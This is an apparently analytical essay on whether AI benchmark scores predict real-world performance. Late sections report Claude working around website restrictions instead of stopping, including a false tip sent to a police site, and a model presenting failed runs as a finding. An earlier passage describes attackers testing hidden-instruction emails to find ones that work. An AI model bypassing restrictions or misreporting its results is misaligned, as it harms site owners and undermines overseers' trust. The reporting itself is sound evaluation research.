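In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning only makes a model more consistent at things it could already do occasionally. They used an artificial set of symbol-rewriting rules and knew everything in the model's original training. After reinforcement learning, the model solved held-out problems that the original model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Yuan and colleagues found the same pattern on harder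 string problems. With five functions, the trained model's lead grew from 4 points on a single attempt to about 25 points with about a thousand attempts each.

### Conditions that separate success from failure

Training a model on separate skills usually does not teach it to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on individual math skills often raised accuracy on those skills above 69%, but in almost all cases the models still failed when a problem required two skills together.

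*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared training on single-step tasks with training on combined tasks. A single-step task might be to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, to get [1, 2, 4, 3]. A combined task continues by deleting the item at position 0 and inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. Training on combined tasks improved performance on both single-step and combined tasks, while training on single steps did little for combined tasks, especially those that mixed insertions with deletions. A pilot study on tool-calling benchmarks, which test more practical work, found preliminary signs of the same asymmetry.

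Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can create the ability to combine skills or only extend it. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) fine-tuned a small model on arithmetic with relabeled numbers, then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts. Accuracy rose substantially if the fine-tuning had included two-part problems but did not improve otherwise, even though the model had learned the individual parts. They acknowledge that this result is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' results.

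Where training started may explain much of the conflict. Yuan and colleagues began with pairs, whereas Krishnamurthy and colleagues went straight to problems with at least three parts. Reinforcement learning needs some correct attempts to reward. Yuan and colleagues gave the model 16 attempts at each problem and discarded problems on which all 16 failed. With 16 attempts, a model that succeeds 5% of the time on each attempt will solve 56% of problems at least once, while one that succeeds 0.1% of the time will solve fewer than 2%.

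*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) supports this explanation. Accuracy on combinations of four string functions stayed below 3% with direct reinforcement learning. Supervised training on combinations brought accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%, with half as much training as the direct method. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) likewise found that training on worked solutions to combined problems, followed by reinforcement learning, improved results on unseen combinations at several depths.

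The practice problems must also require the model to combine skills. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, trained models to write small programs that transform colored grids. Some two-step tasks have a one-step shortcut. For example, flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally gives the same result as a single half-turn. Training examples with such shortcuts were almost useless. An 8-billion-parameter model solved 0.6% of new two-step tasks in at least one of 64 attempts when the training programs had shortcuts, and 18.3% when neither the programs nor the sample grids had them.

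Ma and Anand's models barely progressed beyond the depth they had practiced. Adding 500 three-step examples raised success on three-step tasks from 1.0% to 10.6%, but success on four-step tasks only from 1.4% to 2.4%. Reinforcement learning did not extend the depth either. This result is less hopeful than those of Yuan and colleagues and *Composition-RL*, perhaps partly because of the type of task. Applying functions in a stated order is easier to extend to more steps than working out from examples which functions to apply.

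The arrangement of the steps also matters. He and colleagues included tasks in which separate lines of work must be combined at the end. Their models did almost perfectly on the individual steps, but after training on single steps alone, their accuracy on the full tasks soon fell to near zero. Training on full tasks helped considerably, though accuracy still dropped steeply as the problems grew. A tester who checks only simple chains could therefore overestimate how well a model will do on a project that involves merging several pieces of work.

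## Correlations across models: the case that scores do generalize

The experiments with altered and recombined items looked for gaps within individual models. Comparisons across many models give more reason to trust benchmark scores, because a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyzed twelve benchmarks from a leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. They range from academic knowledge and scientific coding to long documents and paid professional work. Every pair was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean that the two benchmarks ranked the models in exactly the same order.

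Correlations across models are the strongest evidence that scores generalize. The hold-out guarantee covers only new items from the same source, but these correlations let a tester use a model's score on one benchmark to predict its scores on others, written by different people for different purposes.

### The general factor

Factor analysis summarizes such correlations. According to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, it goes back to 1904, when the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. Spearman proposed that a single variable, general intelligence, lay behind all the tests. Applied to AI models, the simplest version is:

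score on a benchmark = loading × general factor + remainder

Scores are in standard deviations above or below the average model. The general factor is one number per model, and the loading measures how strongly the benchmark depends on it. The remainder is the part of the score specific to that model on that benchmark. If the remainders are unrelated, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72. The analyst estimates the loadings from the observed correlations, and adds factors if one cannot reproduce those correlations well.

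Zhu's July 2026 data cover 421 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. The main results rest on the 96 that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. A standard rule for choosing the number of factors kept only one. Zhu extracted three to measure how dominant the first was, and it accounted for 74.5% of the variance the benchmarks shared. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found that one factor explained 75% of the total variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks, though their scores came from the same leaderboard. In people, the comparable figure is typically 40% to 60%.

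Even when one factor dominates, models can still have different strengths. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tested 60 models on 44 tasks and kept eight factors, including one for understanding long documents and one for following instructions. Two models that users rated almost equally, at 1322 and 1316, had clearly different profiles. The number of factors depends partly on the analyst's rule for keeping them, so an analysis that finds one factor and an analysis that finds eight contradict each other less than they seem to.

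In a more practical test, Zhu hid each of the twelve benchmarks in turn and predicted models' scores on it from their scores on the other eleven. Zhu classes four of the twelve as economic benchmarks, including GDPval, which is based on professional work, and Terminal-Bench, in which models carry out tasks through a command line. For these four, predictions from the plain average of a model's other scores explained 77% of the variation between models. Using three factors instead raised this to 81%.

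The gain from using several factors is small but probably real. Using them reduced the squared error by 0.037, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.055, and seven of the eight other benchmarks also showed a gain. However, the gain appeared only with linear prediction methods and reversed with methods based on decision trees, which fitted the economic scores less well. The economic benchmarks also did not form a factor of their own under the rule Zhu fixed in advance. A buyer could therefore get most of the information in these benchmarks from a single overall score, and a little more from the separate scores.

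Academic tests alone might predict economic scores less well. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the eleven used to predict it still included the other three, and Zhu did not hide all four at once.

### Release date and model size

Two scores can rise together without depending on a shared ability. In a school, taller children usually know more words because height and vocabulary both increase with age. Newer AI models likewise tend to be better at most things because developers work on many skills at once. In Zhu's data, release date explained about half of the variation in the first factor (R² = 0.505).

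Zhu then removed the trend over time from every benchmark and repeated the analysis. The first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. With only 96 configurations, the size of this change is very uncertain. The 95% interval runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall.

The correlations arise only partly because newer models are better. Release timing and model scale explained 46% of the variation in economic scores, while the average of a model's other scores explained 77%. The trend over time includes real progress, as Zhu points out, but it cannot help a buyer choose between two models released in the same month.

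Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adjusted for model size instead of date. The study used 4,395 models and 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language tasks. The average correlation between question sets was 0.64, and it was still substantial, at 0.48, after Kearns removed the part of each score that the model's number of parameters predicted.

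Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor is best understood as a stand-in for model size. A standard analysis produced one factor with 72% of the common variance. A second analysis, which included size and transformed the scores to allow for guessing and S-shaped improvement, split most of the variance between three factors with 41%, 36% and 14%. The transformation seems to have caused this split, because using it without information about size gave almost the same shares (41%, 37% and 14%). The fall from 0.64 to 0.48 is therefore better evidence of what size contributes. Kearns's model also predicted hidden question sets with a lower average error than an existing method, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64).

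Krakauer suggests that the general factor may be weakening. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among models released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. The later group has only four models, and Krakauer treats the result as provisional. In Zhu's much larger sample from 2026, the first component still explained 79% of the variance, though that sample mixes models of different ages, which would tend to raise the figure.

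### Predictable averages and unpredictable items

Even a perfect correlation between two benchmarks would not show which items a model will get right. In this invented example, four models each answer five law questions and five medical questions.

| Model | Law questions solved (1–5) | Law score | Medical questions solved (6–10) | Medical score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 20% | 10 | 20% |
| B | 3, 4 | 40% | 6, 9 | 40% |
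| C | 1, 3, 5 | 60% | 7, 8, 9 | 60% |
| D | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 80% | 6, 7, 8, 10 | 80% |

The law score predicts the medical score perfectly, and a single factor accounts for all the variation in the models' scores. Yet exactly two models solve each question, so no question is harder than any other. Model D also fails question 3, which the much weaker model B solves. From D's law score, we could predict that it would get 80% in medicine, but not that it would fail question 9.

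Unsystematic competence can produce a general factor by itself. Krakauer mentions the psychologist Godfrey Thomson's 1916 explanation that tests can correlate without any single general ability, because they draw on overlapping samples of many small processes. For AI models, these processes could be unrelated rules of thumb. Suppose there are many thousands of these rules, each test item requires one, and models know 60% of them on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points between models. Suppose also that two benchmarks each contain 100 randomly chosen items.

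The variance in how much the models know is 0.2², or 0.04. Chance differences in which rules a benchmark requires add 0.002, which is the average variance of a single item, 0.20, divided by 100. The correlation between the two benchmarks is then 0.04/0.042, or about 0.95. This is higher than the average in Zhu's data, even though knowing one rule never helps with another. Benchmarks can therefore be expected to correlate highly whether or not models' skills are systematic.

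Tests of real models show the same contrast between averages and single results. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests adapted from neuropsychology, and the models' overall results correlated at 0.86 with their averages on standard benchmarks. In one of the tests, a model looks for tokens hidden in boxes and loses points for needlessly reopening a box. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the easy picture version three times under identical conditions, and its scores averaged 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.38. The correlation would help someone rank the ten models, but not predict whether Gemini 2.5 Pro would succeed on its next attempt. Similarly, *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports that models with nearly tied scores can differ in how reliably they answer the same question when it is reworded.

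### Predicting success from an item's demands

Predicting which items a model will fail would be much better evidence of systematic competence. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to do this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* by rating what each item demands. They wrote 18 rubrics, each with levels from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the item is and how long it would take a competent person.

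In one example puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Working out where Sally will look for it might rate a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks.

Zhou and colleagues then tested 15 models on these items and gave each model an ability profile. A model's ability on a rubric is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only items whose demands on the other rubrics are no higher than that level. For example, if a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four rubrics and an item demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because the item demands a 4 on the second rubric and the model's ability there is only 2.

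The main predictions came from a more flexible method, a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The researchers trained one for each model, using the item ratings, the model's record of successes and failures, and a measure of how hard each answer is to guess. One baseline was a random forest that used word embeddings, which represent an item's words as numbers. The other was a small Llama model fine-tuned to predict success from the item's text.

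The table shows two measures of each method's predictions. AUROC is the chance that the method rates a randomly chosen success as more likely to succeed than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted and actual success rates. The figures are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

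| Items | Measure | Demand ratings | Embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | AUROC | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| | Calibration error | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| New tasks | AUROC | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| | Calibration error | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| New benchmarks | AUROC | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| | Calibration error | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings were no better than the fine-tuned model at separating successes from failures (measured by AUROC), but they were better calibrated. Their lead in AUROC grew as the items became less familiar. A prediction based only on a model's average accuracy would have an AUROC of 0.5, because it gives every item the same chance of success.

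These results are good evidence that models' failures follow a pattern, and that part of it holds on benchmarks the predictor wasn't trained on. They also suggest that some apparent jaggedness comes from ordinary differences in difficulty. Microsoft's research summary, *ADeLe*, notes that the same model can score above 90% on one reasoning test and below 15% on another because the second is much more demanding.

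The predictions carried over less well for reasoning models. For GPT-4o, AUROC fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks, but for OpenAI's reasoning model o1 it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard items, since o1 solved 84% of the collection. That shortage would be worse for today's leading models, which are much stronger.

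*Nature* published a version of the study on April 1, 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). Microsoft's summary gives an accuracy of about 88% in predicting how GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B will do on new tasks. The 88% may not be the share of predictions that were correct, because it is very close to the AUROCs that the 2025 version reports for the two models on familiar tasks, 0.88 and 0.87. The summary briefly mentions GPT-5, but nobody seems to have published predictions of this kind for the leading models of 2026.

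### What better predictions would have to show

A predictor can reach an AUROC of 0.8 even when many of a model's failures are unpredictable. On a test where half the items are easy and half are hard, a model might solve 95% of the easy items and 45% of the hard ones, with no pattern to its failures within either half. A predictor based only on whether an item is easy or hard would be perfectly calibrated and have an AUROC of about 0.80, roughly what Zhou and colleagues achieved on new tasks. A user could rely on it to cut the failure rate from 30% to 5% by giving the model only easy items, but not to predict which hard items the model would solve or which easy ones it would fail.

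Removing the trick from a riddle leaves most of its demands the same or lower, so a predictor using ratings of this kind would probably give the model at least as good a chance on the altered copy as on the original. Yet Claude Opus 4.6 did far worse on the copies. The rubric for unusual items might help if the rater noticed that the copy was not the famous riddle. But the predictor would still have to learn that a model can do worse on a slightly altered famous item than on a completely new one.

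An AUROC below 1 does not prove that a model's competence is unsystematic either. Random slips, grading errors and crude ratings would all lower it, even if the model's skill followed a simple rule.

Extrapolating from benchmarks to deployment is justified only if predictions hold within narrow groups of items, not just on average. Researchers could test this by collecting items with nearly identical ratings, including altered copies and new combinations of familiar skills. If the predicted chance of success is 95%, the model should succeed on about 95% of the altered copies and about 95% of the new combinations. A model that succeeded on 99% of ordinary items and 50% of altered copies could still average 95%, but the prediction would fail this test.

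The items should also come from real users, and the researchers should fix their predictions before seeing the results. Zhou and colleagues took a step in this direction by testing new benchmarks, but people still choose benchmark questions because they are easy to score. Zhu leaves open whether the leaderboard's correlations extend to professional tasks outside it.

### Agents, long tasks and attackers

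Zhou and colleagues' collection contains few agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps and uses tools. *PACE* (2026) argues that cheaper tests should in principle predict results on such tasks. SWE-bench, for instance, requires planning, writing code and checking it, all of which simpler benchmarks measure. But this argument assumes that a model with the separate skills can combine them, and the experiments on recombination include many cases where models could not.

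There is more direct evidence for coding. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, predicted success on single tasks from four coding benchmarks. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and instructions. The prediction is:

chance of success = σ(model's ability + scaffold's ability − task's difficulty)

The function σ turns any number into a probability, giving 50% when ability equals difficulty and 73% when ability is one unit higher. The researchers estimated a new task's difficulty from its description, the surrounding code, the tests and a correct solution. On all four benchmarks, this worked better than assuming an agent's chance on each task equals its average success rate. The method could also make predictions for a benchmark that was not in its training data, as long as it had data on the model and scaffold from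 other benchmarks.

In deployment, a programmer with a new bug does not have a correct solution yet, so the prediction would have to rely on less information. The formula also assumes that, with the same scaffold, a model with more ability has a better chance on every task, so it cannot represent a strong model that fails a task a weaker one can do, as model D does in the invented example.

Testing agents thoroughly enough to find such cases is expensive. The data for *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) cover 5,230 tasks and 497 agents, but average only 1.2 attempts per tested agent-task pair, too few to tell an occasional failure from a consistent one. Tools can also make up for a model's weaknesses. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) gives the example of software that keeps track of objects the model can no longer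 see. The paper therefore warns that its ability profiles describe models by themselves rather than the systems people deploy.

Long tasks magnify small errors in prediction. If a task has 20 independent steps and the predicted chance of success on each is 95%, the predicted chance of completing all of them is 36%. Zhou and colleagues' predictions had an average calibration error of 3.7 percentage points on new benchmarks. If the true success rate per step differed from the prediction by that much, the chance of completing the task would be 16% if the rate were lower and 77% if it were higher.

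Calibration also needs to be far better when failures must be very rare. For o1, the average error on new benchmarks was 1.5 points, 15 times the failure rate a firm could accept if it needed 99.9% reliability. The error may be smaller on the items the predictor rates as safest. But to be 95% confident that the failure rate on those items was below 0.1%, the firm would need to see about 3,000 successes in a row.

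Attackers make average success rates less relevant, because they choose tasks to exploit a model's weaknesses. Suppose a model correctly handles 95% of emails containing hidden malicious instructions. Someone who tries 100 different emails on their own copy of the system will find about five that work, and can then send only those.

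## Observations of models doing real work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on work that its own staff do. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) graded six models by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. None fully met the standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Yet the two models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number, so a buyer who knew only the index would have had no reason to prefer either.

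### Epoch's tasks

Epoch had run a similar test in October. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, it consisted of 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model got about as much context as a new employee would, plus a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

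The score is the share of a task's requirements that the work meets, and 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% in October. A month later, Fable's successor did much better, but Astra's did not. The rounds may not be strictly comparable, because Epoch drops tasks that models have mastered. It removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing such tasks makes it less surprising that no model met the standard on any task.

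With only 11 tasks, luck could also explain part of the 17-point difference. If the difference between the two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, its average has a standard error of 20/√11, or about 6 points, and a 17-point difference is probably not luck. If the standard deviation is 40 points, the standard error is about 12 points, and luck is a reasonable explanation.

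The models' faults followed a pattern. In research tasks, Hong found that they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too few tokens (the units of text that models read and write), so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities.

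Astra might well have explained the missing answers correctly if someone had shown them to it and asked what could have gone wrong. If so, it had the knowledge but failed to apply it, like the models that could define a concept but not use it. A tester could check this with one extra query.

If two models with the same index score perform differently, the index leaves something out, but a model can lack a skill without its competence being unsystematic. One model could be worse at judging which results matter, and equally bad at it everywhere. The index also averages over areas in which models differ. For example, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, compared with Fable 5.1's 167 for software engineering.

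The models rank differently on other collections of professional tasks. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from areas such as chip design, finance and law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. Epoch's result is therefore good evidence about work like Epoch's, but much weaker evidence about which model is better at work in general.

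Missing context is another possible cause of failure. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a staff researcher asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write a newsletter article and gave it about forty comments over two rounds. The article still had so many small errors that the researcher would rather have started again. The problem was partly that Claude lacked information about the researcher's preferences that a colleague would have learned over months.

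Context is a less convincing explanation for the trouble AI agents had when the researcher asked them to publish an article. Claude struggled to copy the text from one website to another. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in agent, copied the main text but made up the footnotes. Around the same time, Claude built a working web interface for an economic model with more than forty parameters, although many of its predictions were wrong. A person who could build that interface could also copy the text. But these tools date from February 2026, and Mollick (2026) judges in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the unevenness of the newest models is no longer a matter of simple errors.

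### Partial success and finished work

Clients usually need a finished product, so a model can do most of a job well and still be of little use to them. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, at least as well as a paid professional did, as judged by human evaluators. When the index came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives newer figures of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The newer models also had better scaffolding, so the improvement does not come from the models alone.

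A success rate this low does not require any strange gaps in skill. If a project has ten independent parts and the client accepts it only when all ten are good, a model that gets each part right 69% of the time completes 2.5% of projects, and one that gets each part right 83% of the time completes about 16%. Fable 5.2 met an average of 82% of the requirements on Epoch's tasks. A model that meets each of ten independent requirements at that rate meets all ten only 14% of the time, and has about a one-in-five chance of fully completing none of 11 such tasks.

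Models do much better on GDPval, the benchmark based on professional work. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.2 had already matched industry experts on it. One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work* reports that when earlier models lost to the experts, it was mainly because they formatted their work poorly or didn't follow instructions exactly. Such faults might make a model lose a close comparison on a benchmark, but in a freelance project they can lead the client to reject the work.

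OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises GPT-6.2 as producing professional work that matches industry standards. Epoch's result does not refute this claim, because industries and firms differ in what they will accept.

### Code that passes the tests

Software is a good place to study the effect of stricter grading because automatic tests and human reviewers can both evaluate the same code. SWE-bench Verified accepts a model's solution if it passes a set of tests. In an actual project, maintainers decide whether to merge the code, or add it to the project.

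The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects to review 296 solutions by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nearly all the solutions had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written the code. They also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them.

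To allow for this inconsistency, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model with 34% of its solutions accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests (standard error 2.7), compared with 35 points lower without it. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests.

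The adjustment may not make the comparison entirely fair. Maintainers may have recognized some of the human solutions, which were already part of their projects, and that would make the models look worse. Human programmers also usually revise their code after feedback, while the models had only one attempt. METR thinks better prompting could probably fix many of the problems and does not interpret the gap as a limit on what the models can do.

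The maintainers' reasons for rejecting code help separate the possible causes. Some solutions were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which reflects a stricter standard and perhaps instructions that did not mention the conventions. Others broke unrelated code or did not solve the original problem. These failures are closer to unsystematic competence, because the code worked in the cases the tests covered and failed in others. But the tests may have covered too few cases to show that the model had solved the problem.

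Overall acceptance rates can hide progress. Claude Opus 4 had barely more solutions accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were due only to code quality. A firm willing to clean up the code would have found the newer model much more useful.

Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works just as well. To see how common this was, METR had maintainers review 31 solutions that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems. The tests had rejected a valid solution for only one of the problems, so this error did little to offset the cases where tests were too lenient.

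### Whether AI saves developers time

Even a perfect measure of code quality would not show how much AI helps a developer, because that also depends on how the developer uses it. In 2025, METR reported a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects and could use AI tools only on randomly selected tasks. Allowing AI made them take 19% longer. This surprised the researchers, partly because the best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own.

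A developer who uses AI has to explain the task, wait for an answer, check it and often correct it. This can take longer than writing the code unaided, even if the model's competence is perfectly systematic and its answer is usually right. The developers also knew their projects extremely well, including many things the AI did not know, so they had less to gain from its help.

These results are now out of date. In February 2026, the same group reported problems with a follow-up trial. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some withheld tasks for which they particularly wanted it. The remaining tasks were probably the ones on which AI helps least, so the trial would tend to underestimate its benefit. The researchers thought AI was probably speeding developers up more by then than in early 2025, but they could not reliably say by how much.

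Developers who learn where a model fails can stop giving it those tasks. Its success rate in deployment then rises even though the model has not changed, and may exceed its benchmark score. A high success rate among experienced users is therefore poor evidence that the model would do well on tasks they have learned to keep for themselves.

### Separating the possible causes

If a model does worse on a firm's work than on a benchmark, the firm can find out why by changing one thing at a time. Suppose a model scores 90% on a benchmark but completes only 50% of the firm's tasks. The firm could rerun the same tasks with clearer instructions, then with the background documents an employee would have, and then with a round of feedback. It could also apply the benchmark's grading standard to the original answers. If clearer instructions alone raise the success rate to 80%, then unclear instructions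 caused most of the gap.

Any remaining gap could come from unsystematic competence or from the firm's tasks being harder. To find out which, the firm could try several close variants of each failed task. A model that fails every variant probably lacks a skill the task needs, while one that reliably solves some and reliably fails others of the same difficulty has unsystematic competence. As with the altered math problems, the firm would need to run each variant several times to rule out occasional mistakes. Epoch's October test gave each model only one attempt per task.

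### Problems that nobody had solved

The best evidence that models can do more than recall familiar items comes from mathematics. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. *A Riemann proof made with Claude arrives open to any checker* (Linford, 2026) reports that Alpöge posted the proof in a form that the proof checker Lean can read, and that mathematicians confirmed within hours that it compiled. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before it. Alpöge says a draft in ordinary prose ran past 250,000 pages.

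Claude may have recalled many of the techniques in the proof, but nobody had written down this combination of them before, so the training data could not have contained the answer. Recombination on this large a scale is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model is a table of memorized answers.

The length of the draft also suggests how a model can succeed despite its mistakes. If each page had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an uncorrected error, the chance of getting 250,000 pages right would be about one in 70 billion. But if a checker rejected every wrong attempt and the model could try each page up to 20 times, it would have a 79% chance of finishing, even if each attempt at a page had only a 50% chance of being right.

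That calculation treats each attempt as independent, but a model with a gap in its skill will fail the same step every time. In mathematics, it can often avoid the gap by looking for a different proof, but an office worker who needs a particular contract summarized cannot usually give the model a different contract. Success on an open problem therefore shows that the model has enough skill to find at least one route to a solution, but not how many other routes it would have failed on.

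We also hear much more about the problems AI solves than about those it tries and fails to solve. If models tried 100 famous problems and solved five, the chance of success on the next one would be closer to 5% than 100%. To measure breadth, mathematicians would have to list open problems in advance and report every result. Alpöge's expertise may have mattered too, so the proof is better evidence of what Claude can do with a specialist than of what it would do for anyone who asked.

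A proof checker such as Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person has to decide whether that statement captures the original problem. OpenAI's AI produced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces inside atomic nuclei. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version while the 1,147-page written proof remained unreleased.

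Games offer less dramatic evidence that skill carries over to new material. GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its runs at the hardest difficulty of Slay the Spire, a strategy video game released nearly a decade ago. It won 35% at the hardest difficulty of the sequel, which was released in 2026, so its training data contained much less about that game. As Mantell and Stewart note, the sequel's hardest setting is easier, and top human players win about 95% of runs there, compared with 85% in the original. Even so, Astra's success cannot have depended entirely on training data about the first game.

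### Checkable and open-ended tasks

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change.

There is good reason to expect such a divide. When a computer can grade the answers, developers can train a model on millions of problems, and users can let it retry until an answer passes. Neither is easy when the task is to design an informative experiment or a clear graphic. This explanation is consistent with Epoch's October test, in which the leading models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis. It is also consistent with the view of the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra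 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wants.

The evidence that the divide is growing is weaker. In METR's study, scores based on maintainers' decisions rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores on automatic tests, with a standard error of 5.5 points. Among models that had led the field at their release, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. Whether or not the divide is growing, performance on open-ended work is clearly improving. The best result on the Remote Labor Index has risen sixfold, and Fable's average on Epoch's tasks rose by 17 points in a month.

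This divide doesn't explain every failure. Copying text between websites is easy to check, and the February agents still struggled with it. If the divide explained most failures, models would be easier to use safely than the idea of unsystematic competence suggests, because users could trust a model wherever a computer can check the answer, without testing every task. They would still have to apply that rule to parts of a job, since most projects contain both kinds of work. Astra's experiment, for instance, ran as code, but the mistake was in deciding what the missing answers meant.

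### Unintended actions on real websites

Tests can also miss what a model will do with skills it clearly has. In October, Anthropic (2026) reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic judged the overall impact of the incidents minimal.

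Filling in a form or getting around an obstacle takes skill, so the incidents were not failures of competence in the usual sense. A benchmark that checks only whether the model completed the task might even reward the same behavior, giving full marks to a model that bypasses a restriction and failing one that stops to ask for permission. Neither model harms anyone on a practice website, so the difference in harm becomes visible only when the website belongs to someone else.

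Live websites may have triggered behavior that would not occur on practice sites, because they contain obstacles that test designers did not think of. Unclear instructions could also have contributed, if Claude did not know which actions were off limits. Or the behavior may be rare. If a model does something harmful once in 10,000 tasks, a test with 500 tasks has a 95% chance of missing it, even if the test is perfectly realistic. The same model would do it about 100 times in a million tasks.

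Anthropic would need to compare how often such actions occur on practice sites and live sites, using the same tasks and instructions, to tell whether the actions are simply rare or whether models behave differently on the two kinds of site. This is now harder because the company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after the incidents. The suspension protects outsiders from the tests, but it also removes the conditions in which the behavior was discovered.

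## Tests for dangerous capabilities

Evaluators cannot let a model try to help terrorists make a biological weapon, so they have to predict how it would do from its results on safer tasks. If the prediction is mistaken, the first sign could be a catastrophe. A firm that relies too much on a benchmark, by contrast, will usually notice when its own work goes wrong and can then change models.

### From a test score to a decision

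Developers usually argue from test results to a judgment about risk in five steps. The table illustrates these steps with an invented case in which a developer worries that its model could help amateurs steal a famous painting.

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
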